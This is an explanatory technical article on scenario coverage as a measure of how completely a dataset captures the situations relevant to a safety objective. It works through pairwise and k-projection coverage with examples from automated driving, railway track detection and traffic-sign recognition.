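# Scenario coverage as a measure of dataset completeness for a safety objective

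## What it means for a dataset to be complete for a safety objective

Scenario coverage measures how many of the safety-relevant situations on a list appear in a dataset, and whether each appears often enough. Engineers compute it for the data they use to train and test systems that can hurt people when they fail, such as the pedestrian detector in a car or the obstacle detector on a train. Researchers use a related count for the test questions they put to language models. The result supports a claim that the dataset is complete, meaning that it adequately captures every situation relevant to a particular harm. Nobody can check this claim directly, because nobody has an inventory of everything that can happen on a road, for example. Instead, people draw up a finite list, count how many of its situations the dataset covers, and report a percentage. The main difficulties are deciding what belongs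 on the list and working out what the percentage implies about harm when the system is in use.

The list starts from a safety objective, which specifies the harm the system must avoid, precisely enough for someone to decide which situations belong on the list. For example, "Do not hit a pedestrian who is crossing the road ahead" is precise enough, while "Drive safely" is too vague.

Here, a scenario is a type of situation, described by conditions (rain, night) and events (a pedestrian crossing). Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, found no universally applicable definition. Some of the driving literature uses the word only for a sequence of scenes, where a scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it. The looser definition is enough for counting images.

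The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed the system, and it limits which scenarios the dataset must cover. A lack of night images, for example, is a gap only if the ODD includes night driving. The list of scenarios also depends on the system's sensors. Radar cannot detect colour, so, as Glasmacher and colleagues point out, a scenario list for a radar-based function does not need to include the colour of other vehicles. If the same car also has a camera, the list may need to include colour.

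### Data in place of a specification

Conventional safety engineering has less need for such lists because it starts from written requirements. Under ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for functional safety, engineers identify hazards, set safety goals to address them, break those goals down into software requirements, and check each step against the previous one. This procedure depends on someone being able to write the requirements down in full.

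Probably nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) discuss this point in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* and credit it to Spanfelner and colleagues. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. A few rules are still useful. For instance, if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, an engineer can use that fact to filter out false detections. But most of what the component must do is defined only by its training examples, so the dataset serves as part of the specification.

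A training set is a poor substitute for a specification because a specification covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, while a training set is a finite sample and is, in the words of the 2017 paper, "necessarily incomplete". Training also cannot serve as a check, since the trained model is correct by construction with respect to its training data, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviewed the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighted by how strongly it recommends them, and found that only about half still apply without a specification. That figure assumes that engineers can interpret the model's inner workings, which they mostly cannot do for a neural network.

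In their 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues proposed a partial solution. The top-level requirement ("identify pedestrians") is abstract, but engineers can state it completely and trace it to a hazard. They can also write detailed requirements for the data and check that what they collect meets them. Salay and colleagues conceded that this leaves completeness unsolved, but suggested that coverage could serve "as a surrogate" for it, as it already does in software test design. They made this suggestion in one sentence, by analogy, and gave no argument that high coverage leads to a low failure rate. They also doubted that better training sets alone could ever make the error rate low enough for the highest-risk functions, and recommended backup measures such as redundant recognisers trained on different data.

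### From lines of code to situations

Scenario coverage is analogous to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) explains why code coverage fails for robots. Suppose a robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Tests in all three conditions exercise every branch of the weather code but don't reveal that the robot has no plan for snow. Counting parts of the program can't expose this fault, because the program has no code for snow. The paper proposes counting situations in the world instead.

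Alexander and colleagues use the example of a simulated car at road junctions. They simplified the road map so that roads meet only from the four compass directions, which leaves 15 possible junction shapes, and they chose four kinds of road user: car, bicycle, heavy goods vehicle and pedestrian. If the car under test must meet each shape and each road user at least once, the testers have 19 items to cover. If it must meet each road user at each shape, they have 60. Alexander and colleagues call the share of items covered "proportional completeness". They argued that such a measure is practical only if testers can calculate a percentage and can reach 100% under realistic conditions. The percentage of faults found fails the first condition because nobody knows the total number of faults.

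Alexander and colleagues assumed that the system behaves the same, or at least fails the same way, throughout each box, which they call a uniformity hypothesis. They acknowledged that this assumption easily fails. A lorry turning at a junction takes longer to clear it than a car and swings its back wheels out further, so a robot car that does not allow for this may turn into the lorry's path. Yet a test in which the lorry goes straight on ticks the same box, so testers could tick all 60 boxes without running the dangerous case. A dataset has the same problem, because "pedestrian crossing at night in rain" includes both drizzle under street lamps and a downpour on an unlit road. They also warned in a footnote that it is "quite unclear" how much confidence to draw from any percentage below 100. They meant the measure as one check among several, and their group still uses it that way. *SCALOFT*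 (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) builds test cases from it for a drone that flies in a mine.

A decade later, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from the European SUNRISE project on automated driving, sorts current coverage measures by those same two conditions. Some measures compare probability distributions estimated from more and from less data. Their values range from zero to infinity, so there is no obvious point at which to stop collecting data. Another represents each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid in a space of parameters such as speed and deceleration, then divides the volume filled so far by an estimate of the volume that could be filled. The result is a percentage, but it reaches 100% only with infinite data. The measures that can reach 100% with finite data are mostly those that use a list of states, regions or labels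 fixed beforehand. A fixed list is convenient, but a full score on it gives no information about what the list omits.

### Four quantities

Four different numbers could be used to measure how complete a dataset is, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 images collected for the pedestrian objective. Of these, 2,000 show a pedestrian crossing: 1,900 by day in dry weather, 90 by day in rain, 10 at night in dry weather, and none at night in rain. These four combinations are the relevant scenarios on the list. Let N be the number of images, K the number of listed scenarios, and nₛ the number of images that show scenario s.

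**Sample share** is the fraction of samples that show at least one relevant scenario:

sample share = (samples showing any relevant scenario) / N

Here 2,000 of the collection's 10,000 items, or 20%, bear on the objective. This share is useful to know when storage and labelling cost money.

**Scenario coverage** is the fraction of listed scenarios that have at least a required number of samples, m:

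coverage = (number of scenarios with nₛ ≥ m) / K

If one image is enough, three of the four scenarios qualify and coverage is 75%. If the requirement is 100 images, only dry daytime qualifies and coverage drops to 25%. That seems harsh on the rainy daytime scenario, which has 90, so a second version gives partial credit:

coverage with partial credit = (1/K) × Σₛ min(nₛ / m, 1)

With m = 100, the four scenarios contribute 100, 90, 10 and 0 images towards a target of 400, so coverage is 200/400, or 50%. The same images have produced coverage figures of 75%, 25% and 50%, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold and counting rule. Thresholds of this kind are used in practice. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, a conference poster, for example, computes the percentage of scenario categories that have at least n scenarios with the desired labels.

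A test set needs 100 images rather than one because the number of images limits what anyone can infer about failures. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of ten independent night images, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it finds the pedestrian in all of 100 images, the bound falls to about 3%. These bounds hold only if the images are independent, and 100 consecutive frames of one person crossing a street are much closer to one observation than to 100.

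Adding 2,000 more crossings, all by day in dry weather, raises the sample share from 20% to 33% (4,000 of 12,000). All three coverage figures stay the same because the new images belong to the one scenario that already had plenty. A team that reported only the sample share would show steady progress even if it never collected an image of a pedestrian on a rainy night.

The weakness of coverage as a measure is that it depends on K. If the team deletes weather from the list, only day and night remain, and with a threshold of one image, coverage rises to 100% with no new data. Coverage is also 100% if the team checks each condition separately, because day, night, dry and rain all occur somewhere among the crossings. Only a count of condition pairs reveals the missing combination. A list can also include combinations that cannot occur, such as the 2025 review's example of rain inside a tunnel,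 which lower the score even though there is nothing to fix.

**The share of operational probability covered** weights each scenario by how often the system will meet it:

probability covered = sum of pₛ over all scenarios with nₛ ≥ m

Here pₛ is the probability that a crossing in real operation belongs to scenario s. These probabilities have to be estimated by observing the roads where the car will drive, because the dataset cannot supply them. Suppose that 70% of crossings there happen by day in dry weather, 15% by day in rain, 12% at night in dry weather and 3% at night in rain. With a threshold of one image, the dataset has a coverage of 75% but covers 97% of operational probability, because the scenario it misses, night in rain, is one of four scenarios but accounts for 3% of crossings.

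**Operational risk** is the expected harm in use:

risk = Σₛ (frequency of s) × (probability of failure in s) × (severity of a failure in s)

The frequency might be measured in encounters per thousand kilometres and the severity in expected injuries, and the sum must include every scenario the system meets, listed or not. The formula does not include the sample counts nₛ. A dataset affects risk only through the failure probabilities: more training images of a scenario may lower its failure probability, and more test images make the estimate of that probability more precise. Both effects vary by scenario. If the detector fails often enough on rainy nights, the 3% of crossings that happen then can account for most of the harm.

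Current practice includes the parts of the sum but mostly keeps them separate. ISO 26262 grades exposure from E0 (a situation considered incredible) to E4 (almost certain to occur during a single drive), and each step between E1 and E4 is roughly a factor of ten. The 2025 review treats exposure, outcome severity and coverage as separate kinds of metric, suggests exposure as a weight in the safety argument, and leaves combining metrics to future research.

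### Completeness, coverage, representativeness and balance

Glasmacher and colleagues distinguish completeness from coverage most clearly. They treat completeness as a yes-or-no property, which a list of scenario categories has for a given use "if all relevant driving situations are adequately captured". Coverage is the degree to which a set of scenarios or parameter values represents the ODD or a predefined list. They apply completeness to the list and coverage to the data that fill it, because a list of scenario types might leave nothing out, but speeds and distances vary continuously, so no dataset could contain every concrete crossing.

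Nobody can prove that a list leaves nothing out, so they tested theirs by trying to refute its completeness. They applied a scheme of basic traffic interactions to inD, a set of 13,499 trajectories recorded at four urban intersections. Their rules found 59,253 instances of the listed interactions, with at least one occurring in every second of the recordings. The test could have failed, because an unlisted kind of event could have shown up as a period with no listed interaction. But it covered only four intersections, and they concede that the dataset is far from complete for any reasonable ODD. They add that a list which is complete today may become incomplete when a new type of road user appears. The 2025 review also points out that their definition never explains what "adequately" means. In the pedestrian example, this leaves open whether one image is enough or 100 are needed.

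"Completeness" is also used in other ways. The 2025 review uses it for the depth of a scenario description, which is complete if it contains everything needed to simulate or evaluate the scenario, such as vehicle speeds and lighting. It uses "coverage" for the breadth of the whole set of scenarios over the ODD. The documentation of DataEval, a software tool for inspecting datasets, uses "completeness" in a geometric sense. The tool maps images to points in a low-dimensional space, divides that space into boxes and reports the empty ones. A person then has to decide which empty boxes matter, because some would hold only irrelevant images, such as images of flying cars.

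ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, has the notion of completeness closest to what a safety objective requires. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) paraphrases it as the requirement that the data, including their metadata, should "effectively cover the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios, and plausible data perturbations". A dataset with no night images, for example, fails this requirement if the car will drive at night. The paper rates well-known driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and finds only partial evidence of completeness, because their publications set no explicit coverage targets. Its own sample requirements show how easily a requirement can measure volume instead of coverage. One asks for at least 10,000 images, all annotated, which 10,000 annotated pictures of dry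 daytime streets would satisfy. Reviewers check separately whether 10,000 images are enough for the ODD.

None of these four works defines completeness as the sample share. A dataset of 10,000 dry daytime crossings would have a sample share of 100% but lack three of the four scenarios.

Representativeness is a different property again: how closely the frequencies in the dataset match those in operation. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure it as a distance between two distributions. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

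distance = ½ × Σₛ |qₛ − pₛ|

where qₛ is the scenario's share in the dataset and pₛ its share in operation. Zero is a perfect match and one means no overlap at all. They compare the data with the target operational domain, the real-world conditions the system may encounter, which can differ from the ODD its designers had in mind. Since nobody knows those real-world frequencies exactly, they estimate them from limited observations and report a range for the distance instead of a single value.

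A dataset is balanced if it has the same number of examples of each scenario, regardless of how often each scenario occurs on the road. The table applies the measures to the original pedestrian dataset, the enlarged one, and two alternatives that also have 2,000 crossings among 10,000 images. It uses the operational frequencies assumed above.

| Dataset | Crossings: dry day / rainy day / dry night / rainy night | Sample share | Coverage, 1 image required | Coverage, 100 required, partial credit | Distance from operation |
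|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,900 / 90 / 10 / 0 | 20% | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| With 2,000 more dry daytime crossings | 3,900 / 90 / 10 / 0 | 33% | 75% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Balanced | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Representative | 1,400 / 300 / 240 / 60 | 20% | 100% | 90% | 0 |

The balanced dataset has full coverage and is the least representative of the four. The representative dataset exactly matches how often each condition occurs on the road, but has only 60 of the 100 required images of rainy nights. Salay and Czarnecki warned in their 2018 report that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because those cases tend to be rare. Since rainy nights account for 3% of crossings, a team needs more than 3,300 crossings to collect 100 rainy-night ones if its data must be representative, compared with 400 if it balances the data.

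## Counting pairs of conditions in a perception dataset

The pedestrian example has only two conditions, time of day and weather, so there are four scenarios and a team could hope to collect them all. Each additional condition multiplies the number of scenarios. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are 3,486,784,401 scenarios, far more than any team can photograph. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018) proposed counting pairs of values instead, such as rain with mud or mud with a bend. They designed this scenario coverage metric for the neural networks that interpret camera images in automated cars.

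The idea of counting pairs comes from combinatorial testing, in which software engineers run enough tests for every pair of settings to occur at least once, because they expect most faults to depend on one or two settings. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues cite case studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors came from one setting or a combination of two. Those studies concern conventional code, so they support the method for neural networks only indirectly.

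Engineers still use pairwise coverage. Sahu and Carlan (2024) applied it to railway data in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*. In aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an objective of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) anticipates pairwise coverage of the parameters in the operational design domain (ODD).

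The 2018 paper links the metric to completeness, but completeness there means only that the training data have "possibly covered all important scenarios". This is weaker than the yes-or-no property Glasmacher and colleagues describe.

### The pair table

Engineers first list the operating conditions and their possible values. In the paper's example, these are weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), road surface (stone, mud, tarmac) and road shape (straight, curvy). They label every image with one value for each condition, then draw a table for every pair of conditions. Weather by surface has nine cells, weather by shape has six, and surface by shape has six, for a total of 21 cells. They mark each cell that contains at least one image. The metric is the number of marked cells divided by the total number of cells.

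| Images in the dataset | Weather by surface | Weather by shape | Surface by shape | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny, stone, straight; rainy, tarmac, curvy | 2 of 9 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6/21 = 29% |
| the same two, plus cloudy, mud, curvy | 3 of 9 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 9/21 = 43% |

(The paper first prints the denominator as 2+6+6, a misprint for the 9+6+6 that it uses later.)

The third image adds three cells, the most any one image can add. Another sunny photograph of a straight stone road would add none. Covering every pair takes at least nine images, because each image fills only one of the nine weather-by-surface cells. Nine are enough if every weather and every surface appears with both road shapes. Covering every combination of weather, surface and road shape would take 18.

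*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), which describes an open-source toolbox, applies the count to six photographs of the A9 motorway near Munich. It uses five conditions: weather, day or night, the car's lane, the curve of the road, and a dry or wet surface. These give 72 full combinations and 57 pair cells. The six photographs cover 8.3% of the full combinations and 56% of the pair cells (32 of 57). The toolbox also computes which image to collect next, in this case a cloudy night on a dry road, in the inner lane, on a right-hand bend, which would fill seven more cells. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) prints a nine-test table that covers every pair for five parameters with the same numbers of values, so a team starting from nothing could fill all 57 cells with nine images.

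All six photographs show the same place. Location is not one of the five conditions, so a dataset can score 56% even if every image comes from one stretch of motorway. Coverage supports only one goal in the toolbox's larger safety argument. The others include correct labels, accuracy in each scenario, robustness to image noise and monitoring during operation. Engineers used a proprietary version of the toolbox to examine a motorway-driving component that Audi had developed.

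### Weights, rules and larger groups of conditions

The pair table is one case of k-projection coverage, which Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, defined for groups of any size k. Projecting an image means looking at k of its conditions and ignoring the rest. If k is 1, the measure checks each value separately. If k is 2, it checks pairs, and if k equals the number of conditions, it checks the full list. The general formula also allows a cell to require several images and leaves out impossible cells:

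coverage = Σ min(n, w) / Σ w

Both sums run over every choice of k conditions and every combination of their values that can occur. For each combination, n is the number of images that contain it and w is the number required. The minimum gives partial credit, as in the earlier formula. Experts give each value a whole-number weight, and w is normally the product of the weights of the values in the combination.

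The score depends heavily on k. The paper gives an example with six images and three conditions, each with three possible values. Three images share one full combination of values, two share another, and the sixth has its own. No two combinations share a value, and every value has a weight of 2. The paper calculates the first two rows below, and the third follows from the same formula.

| k | Images required per cell | Credited / required | Coverage |
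|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15/18 | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 18/108 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 6/216 | 3% |

A team can use weights to make the count reflect its safety objective. If the harm to avoid is hitting pedestrians at night, experts can give "night" and "pedestrian ahead" a weight of 3 each, and the cell for that pair then needs nine images. The paper treats weights as relative importance but gives no method for deriving them from accident severity or scenario frequency, so experts have to set them by judgement.

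Experts also write rules that exclude impossible combinations, for example that a car on a one-lane road cannot be in the second lane. Cheng and colleagues assume that the experts propose largely independent conditions and therefore need few rules. But real conditions often depend on each other. Rain usually makes the road wet, and a wet road usually reflects light. Near-duplicate conditions also distort the score. If a list has separate entries for rain, wet road and wipers on, the same few rainy images fill cells in many tables, and weather counts for more than anyone intended.

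In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say that when conditions depend on each other, engineers can delete the combinations that physics rules out. If data only suggest that a combination is very unlikely, the paper recommends deleting it only if the certification authority agrees. This caution makes sense because a rare combination can still be dangerous.

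The attraction of small k is how slowly the table grows. For n conditions with v values each, the full list has vⁿ entries, while the k-projection table has

(number of ways to choose k of the n conditions) × vᵏ

cells. With 20 conditions of three values, there are 190 pairs of conditions with nine cells each, or 1,710 cells. For triples there are 1,140 × 27 = 30,780 cells. (The paper prints 10,260, which is 1,140 × 9.) Adding a 21st condition triples the full list to more than ten billion entries but adds only 180 pair cells. In the language of complexity theory, the full list grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and the k-projection table grows polynomially as long as k stays fixed.

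A dataset usually needs far fewer images than there are cells, because each image fills many pair cells (190 in the 20-condition example). Gladisch and colleagues built a model of roads and lanes with 15 conditions, which can combine in about 1.8 trillion ways. The model has 6,604 pair cells, and 420 tests cover them all.

### Choosing the next image

If there are no rules about which scenarios are permitted, a computer can calculate the score quickly by counting cells. Otherwise, it has to check for each cell whether any permitted scenario contains it. This is a satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every such problem quickly, although solvers are often fast in practice. Calculating exact coverage of the full list is harder still, because the computer has to count every permitted combination rather than find one.

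Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka also studied how hard it is to fill the gaps with as few images as possible. For k = 1 without rules, they gave a fast algorithm that finds the smallest set. For k = 3, they proved that it is hard to find even the best single image to add. Their proof uses a standard logic puzzle, deciding whether some assignment of yes-or-no variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause names three variables. For each clause, they put one image in the dataset that occupies the cell whose values would violate it. A new image can then fill an empty cell in every triple table only if its values satisfy all the clauses. A fast method for choosing the best image would therefore also solve the puzzle, and no fast method for the puzzle is known.

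In practice, a team does not need the smallest possible set of images. The paper's method chooses one image at a time with 0-1 integer programming, a standard optimisation technique in which every variable is either zero or one. One set of variables records which value the new image has for each condition, with exactly one value allowed per condition. A second set records which unfilled cells the image would fill, and the solver maximises their sum. This finds the best image to add at each step, but the final set can be larger than the smallest complete set.

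The paper tests the procedure on a prototype for a front-car detector, which finds the vehicle ahead in a camera image. The test uses six conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy, rainy), a straight or curvy lane, one or two lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. These produce 70 pair cells, one of which is impossible because a one-lane road has no second lane. The test started with five captured images. Whenever the solver chose a scenario, a plug-in for the driving simulator Carla set up the weather, camera angle and traffic, and took a picture from the simulated car. The software could also use a generative network to make the simulator's output look more like a photograph. Six generated images were enough to fill the remaining cells.

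The final 11 images cover all the pairs but at most 11 of the 72 possible full combinations. The paper plots the rise in coverage and gives no detection results, so the prototype shows that a team can fill the table automatically, but not whether doing so finds or prevents errors. Other researchers later tested whether such coverage predicts errors in image classifiers. A simulated rainy street also counts as much as a real one, although simulated rain may affect a detector differently.

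Gladisch and colleagues measured how many tests targeted selection saves. They used ten conditions to describe a child crossing a junction in front of a car. After applying one rule, they had 9,216 full combinations and 321 pair cells. A combinatorial testing tool filled all the cells with 21 tests, while 21 tests drawn at random left about 28 cells empty on average. With 50 random tests, about three cells stayed empty, and 100 usually filled them all. Filling every cell with data from ordinary driving would probably take many more examples, because snow and ice are much rarer on most roads than in a random draw from a list of values.

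### One image for a whole cell

Counting a cell as covered once it contains one image relies on the uniformity hypothesis of Alexander and colleagues, that a system behaves similarly in all situations within a cell. This hypothesis is less plausible for pairs of conditions than for road junctions, because a cell such as rain on a bend includes day and night, mud and tarmac, and roads with and without oncoming traffic.

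Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, replaced the hypothesis with a weaker belief, which experts hold until a test contradicts it, that images with the same values for every condition lead to the same result. Suppose a front-vehicle detector has succeeded on every daytime image with a vehicle ahead, and then misses a white trailer truck in heavy snow. Engineers may decide that the network is at fault and correct it. Otherwise they have to refine the list of conditions, either by adding snow or by splitting vehicles into white and non-white.

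A refinement can bring coverage below 100%, because the new value may have no images in combination with most of the others. In theory, restoring full pair coverage can take very few images. If one of 20 three-valued conditions gains a new value, that value forms 57 pairs with the values of the other 19 conditions, and as few as three images could cover them all. In a larger example, Gladisch and colleagues added road friction to their road model. The 420 existing tests had all assumed normal friction, and 63 new ones restored full coverage. But a team can refine its list only for differences it knows about, and in the truck example it learns of the difference from a failure.

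Cheng and Yan tried automatic refinement on a small network that keeps a car in its lane, using six numerical inputs such as sideways velocity. They began with a single range for each input and split a range whenever two test cases in the same cell produced different classes of steering command, from strong left to strong right. Sideways velocity had 28 ranges after 1,000 test cases and 41 after 80,000. The number of splits for each input depended partly on the order in which the program tried the inputs. The splits indicate how finely a team may have to divide a condition before one sample can reasonably stand for the rest. They do not indicate errors, since a good controller must steer differently at different velocities.

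### Combinations of three or more conditions

Pair coverage can be perfect when the most dangerous scenario is missing. Take three conditions: day or night, dry or rainy, and a pedestrian in light or dark clothing. Four images fill all 12 pair cells:

- day, dry, light clothing
- day, rainy, dark clothing
- night, dry, dark clothing
- night, rainy, light clothing

The dataset has no example of a pedestrian in dark clothing on a rainy night. Its pairwise coverage is still 100%, because every pair of conditions occurs, including night with rain, night with dark clothing, and rain with dark clothing. Coverage of triples is only 50%, because four of the eight possible combinations of all three conditions are missing.

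The evidence on how often detectors fail on such triples is slight. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) shows a detector's output on four simulated configurations of a car and a pedestrian that differ only in the type of vehicle, its colour and the colour of the pedestrian's trousers. When the vehicle and trousers were blue, the detector found both the car and the pedestrian. When both were white, it missed the car. When the vehicle type changed too, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. The type of a nearby vehicle can therefore affect whether a network detects a person, which few experts would write down as a rule. But the two colours changed together, so we cannot tell from these images whether the failures need all three conditions or only two.

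A team that is worried about triples can raise k. Gladisch and colleagues report the cost for their junction model:

| Conditions per group | Cells to fill | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

Covering triples of conditions takes about three and a half times as many tests as covering pairs, which many teams could manage. Covering groups of eight takes almost half as many tests as covering all 9,216 combinations. These are counts of abstract test descriptions, with one test per cell, and requiring 100 images per cell would raise them sharply.

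The 2026 paper on verifiable ODD coverage rejects this compromise. It defines coverage as sufficient only when the tests reach every combination of value ranges, except those that engineers can prove are impossible or not critical. Its case study is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five variables, including relative altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest. Removing combinations shrank the space by roughly 60%, and 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data were available. Covering every remaining combination is feasible with five variables and a simulator, but not with 20 conditions in camera images. Stefani and colleagues also describe covering a range as necessary for correct behaviour but not sufficient.

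### The cost of labels

These counts require every image to be labelled for every condition. For 10,000 images and 20 conditions, that is 200,000 labels. Public datasets often lack them. When Gladisch and colleagues analysed Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, they found no sufficiently detailed description of conditions. They instead used the dataset's object outlines and treated each of 34 classes, such as "bus" or "tunnel", as a condition with two values, present or absent.

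By this measure, the 2,307 training images covered 89.8% of 2,244 pair cells, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%. In principle, 13 images could cover every cell. Most of the gaps in the training set involved three labels that have the same value in every image, including the label for the camera car. Adding a picture without the camera car would raise the score but probably wouldn't improve safety. The lack of tunnels in the validation set is more serious, at least for a car that will drive through them, but both kinds of gap count the same in the score.

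Wrong labels usually make coverage look better than it is. Suppose that none of 10,000 images shows snow, but a labelling program wrongly reports snow in one image in a thousand. About ten images would then carry the label, and together they can fill most of the pair cells for snow. Missed labels do less damage, because a cell with 100 real examples stays full even if the program overlooks 20 of them. Requiring more than one image per cell helps against false labels only if the minimum is higher than the number of errors. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* uses general-purpose AI models to label image conditions and includes a step to handle their labelling errors.

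Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, tried to make labelling cheap enough for a whole fleet of vehicles. They used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds each from cars operated by the company Nuro. The labels were 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path, from a taxonomy that researchers had developed in a large study of human drivers. The work had three stages:

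1. An annotation program designed by experts labelled 10,000 scenes.
2. The authors trained a vision-language model, Gemma-3-12B, on 8,000 of these scenes and used it to label the other 80,000 from a few still frames each.
3. They trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce the larger model's labels. Its input is the set of internal features that the car's perception software has already computed, so it does not have to process the video again.

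On the 2,000 scenes held back from the first stage, the larger model reached an average F1 score of 0.84 against the original labels, and SCOUT reached 0.80. (F1 combines precision, the share of reported conflicts that are correct, with recall, the share of actual conflicts that the model reports.) SCOUT's score fell to 0.70 when it was trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 80,000, so the machine-made labels helped considerably. Labeling a scene takes a human annotator 10 to 15 minutes, the larger model 69 seconds and SCOUT 7.3 seconds. For all 90,000 scenes, this comes to at least 15,000 hours of human work or about 180 hours of computing with SCOUT.

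The paper calls the original labels human-labelled ground truth, but also explains that the annotation program was mostly automated, so an F1 of 0.80 largely measures agreement with expert-written rules. SCOUT's average precision was 0.82, so nearly one in five of its reported conflicts was wrong by the standard of those labels. These errors hardly affect coverage for a common conflict, but a few false reports of a rare one could make an empty category appear covered.

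SCOUT also provides only some of the labels a pair table needs. It records whether a type of conflict occurred, but counting conflicts at night or in rain would require further labels for weather, light and road surface. The paper does not report what share of the 68 conflict types the fleet's data cover.

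## A railway test set with 99.7% coverage and no fog

A pair table can be almost full even though the system fails in a common kind of weather that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan (2024) counted pairs of labels in a collection of railway images and found 712 of a possible 714. Their weather labels did not include fog, and when they added artificial fog to the test images, their model's accuracy score fell by about a quarter.

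Sahu and Carlan wanted test data that expose errors, an idea they took from defect-based software testing, where a good test is likely to reveal a fault at reasonable cost. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as pair coverage, and add images until the dataset reaches a target value. They then compare the model's results on the new and old images. Worse results on the new images mean those images have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping. Engineers also have to judge which images are realistic, since a program that only looks for missing combinations may suggest sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

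### The railway images

The images came from RailSem19, a public dataset of 8,500 views from the front of trains and trams. In *RailSem19*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues describe choosing the views from 530 videos that rail enthusiasts filmed in 38 countries and in all four seasons. Every pixel has a label such as rail track, vegetation or person. The labels for rails and trains come from hand-drawn outlines. A network trained on road scenes supplied most of the background labels, and people checked its output.

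Sahu and Carlan trained a neural network on 4,200 of the images to find the track, and tested it on 1,000. They scored it by mean intersection over union (IoU). For a single class, such as track, the formula is:

IoU = (track pixels in both the model's output and the reference) / (track pixels in at least one of them)

If the output and the reference each have 100 track pixels and share 80 of them, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. The mean IoU over all classes was 57.68% on the original test images.

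This mean gives every class the same weight. Zendel and colleagues tested a different network on their dataset, and its mean was almost identical, at 57.6%, but it scored 94.7% for sky, 81.9% for rail track and only 46.7% for people. If the safety objective is to avoid hitting people on the line, the score for people matters much more than the mean, and Sahu and Carlan do not report that score.

For the coverage count, the paper lists 20 labels, nearly all of them objects or surfaces, such as road, fence, traffic light, human and truck. It does not explain how the 714 pairs arise (20 labels, each present or absent, would give 760) or identify the two missing pairs.

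The 99.71% score is less impressive given where the labels came from. RailSem19 has classes for things that occur in railway scenes, so a list based on them consists mostly of things the images show. Weather is not one of the classes, although WildDash, the website that distributes the dataset, advertises "difficult weather / lighting". The weather labels that Sahu and Carlan report for the test images are sunny, rainy and cloudy, and they presumably added these themselves. Because fog was missing, they applied synthetic fog to all the test images and ran the same model again, and its mean IoU fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

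### Adding fog to the list

Suppose that the images cover C of the T pairs on a list. A new label creates d more pairs, and the images already cover c of these. Coverage is then:

new coverage = (C + c) / (T + d)

Coverage falls if c/d is smaller than C/T. If no image shows what the label stands for, c is zero and coverage drops to C/(T + d), which is below C/T for any positive d, even though the data have not changed.

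Adding fog as a fourth kind of weather would create one new pair with each value of every other condition. With twenty labels that can each be present or absent, that makes about 40 empty cells, and coverage would fall to 94.4% (712/754). Adding four more kinds of weather that the images lack, such as snow and hail, would create another 160 empty cells and lower coverage to 78% (712/914).

If the test set gains an artificially foggy copy of every image, each object in the original images also appears in fog. All 40 new cells are then filled, as long as every label is present in some images and absent from others. Coverage rises to 752/754, or 99.7%, the same percentage as before fog was considered, even though every foggy image is a processed copy of a clear one.

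### Snow on stop signs and noise in the camera

In the other study, Sahu and Carlan used a German collection of photographs of 43 types of traffic sign to test a model that recognises stop signs. They measured the false-negative rate, the share of stop signs that the model misses, because missing a stop sign can cause a worse accident than seeing one that isn't there. Synthetic snow, which was not among the covered conditions, raised the rate from 3.33% to 32.6%.

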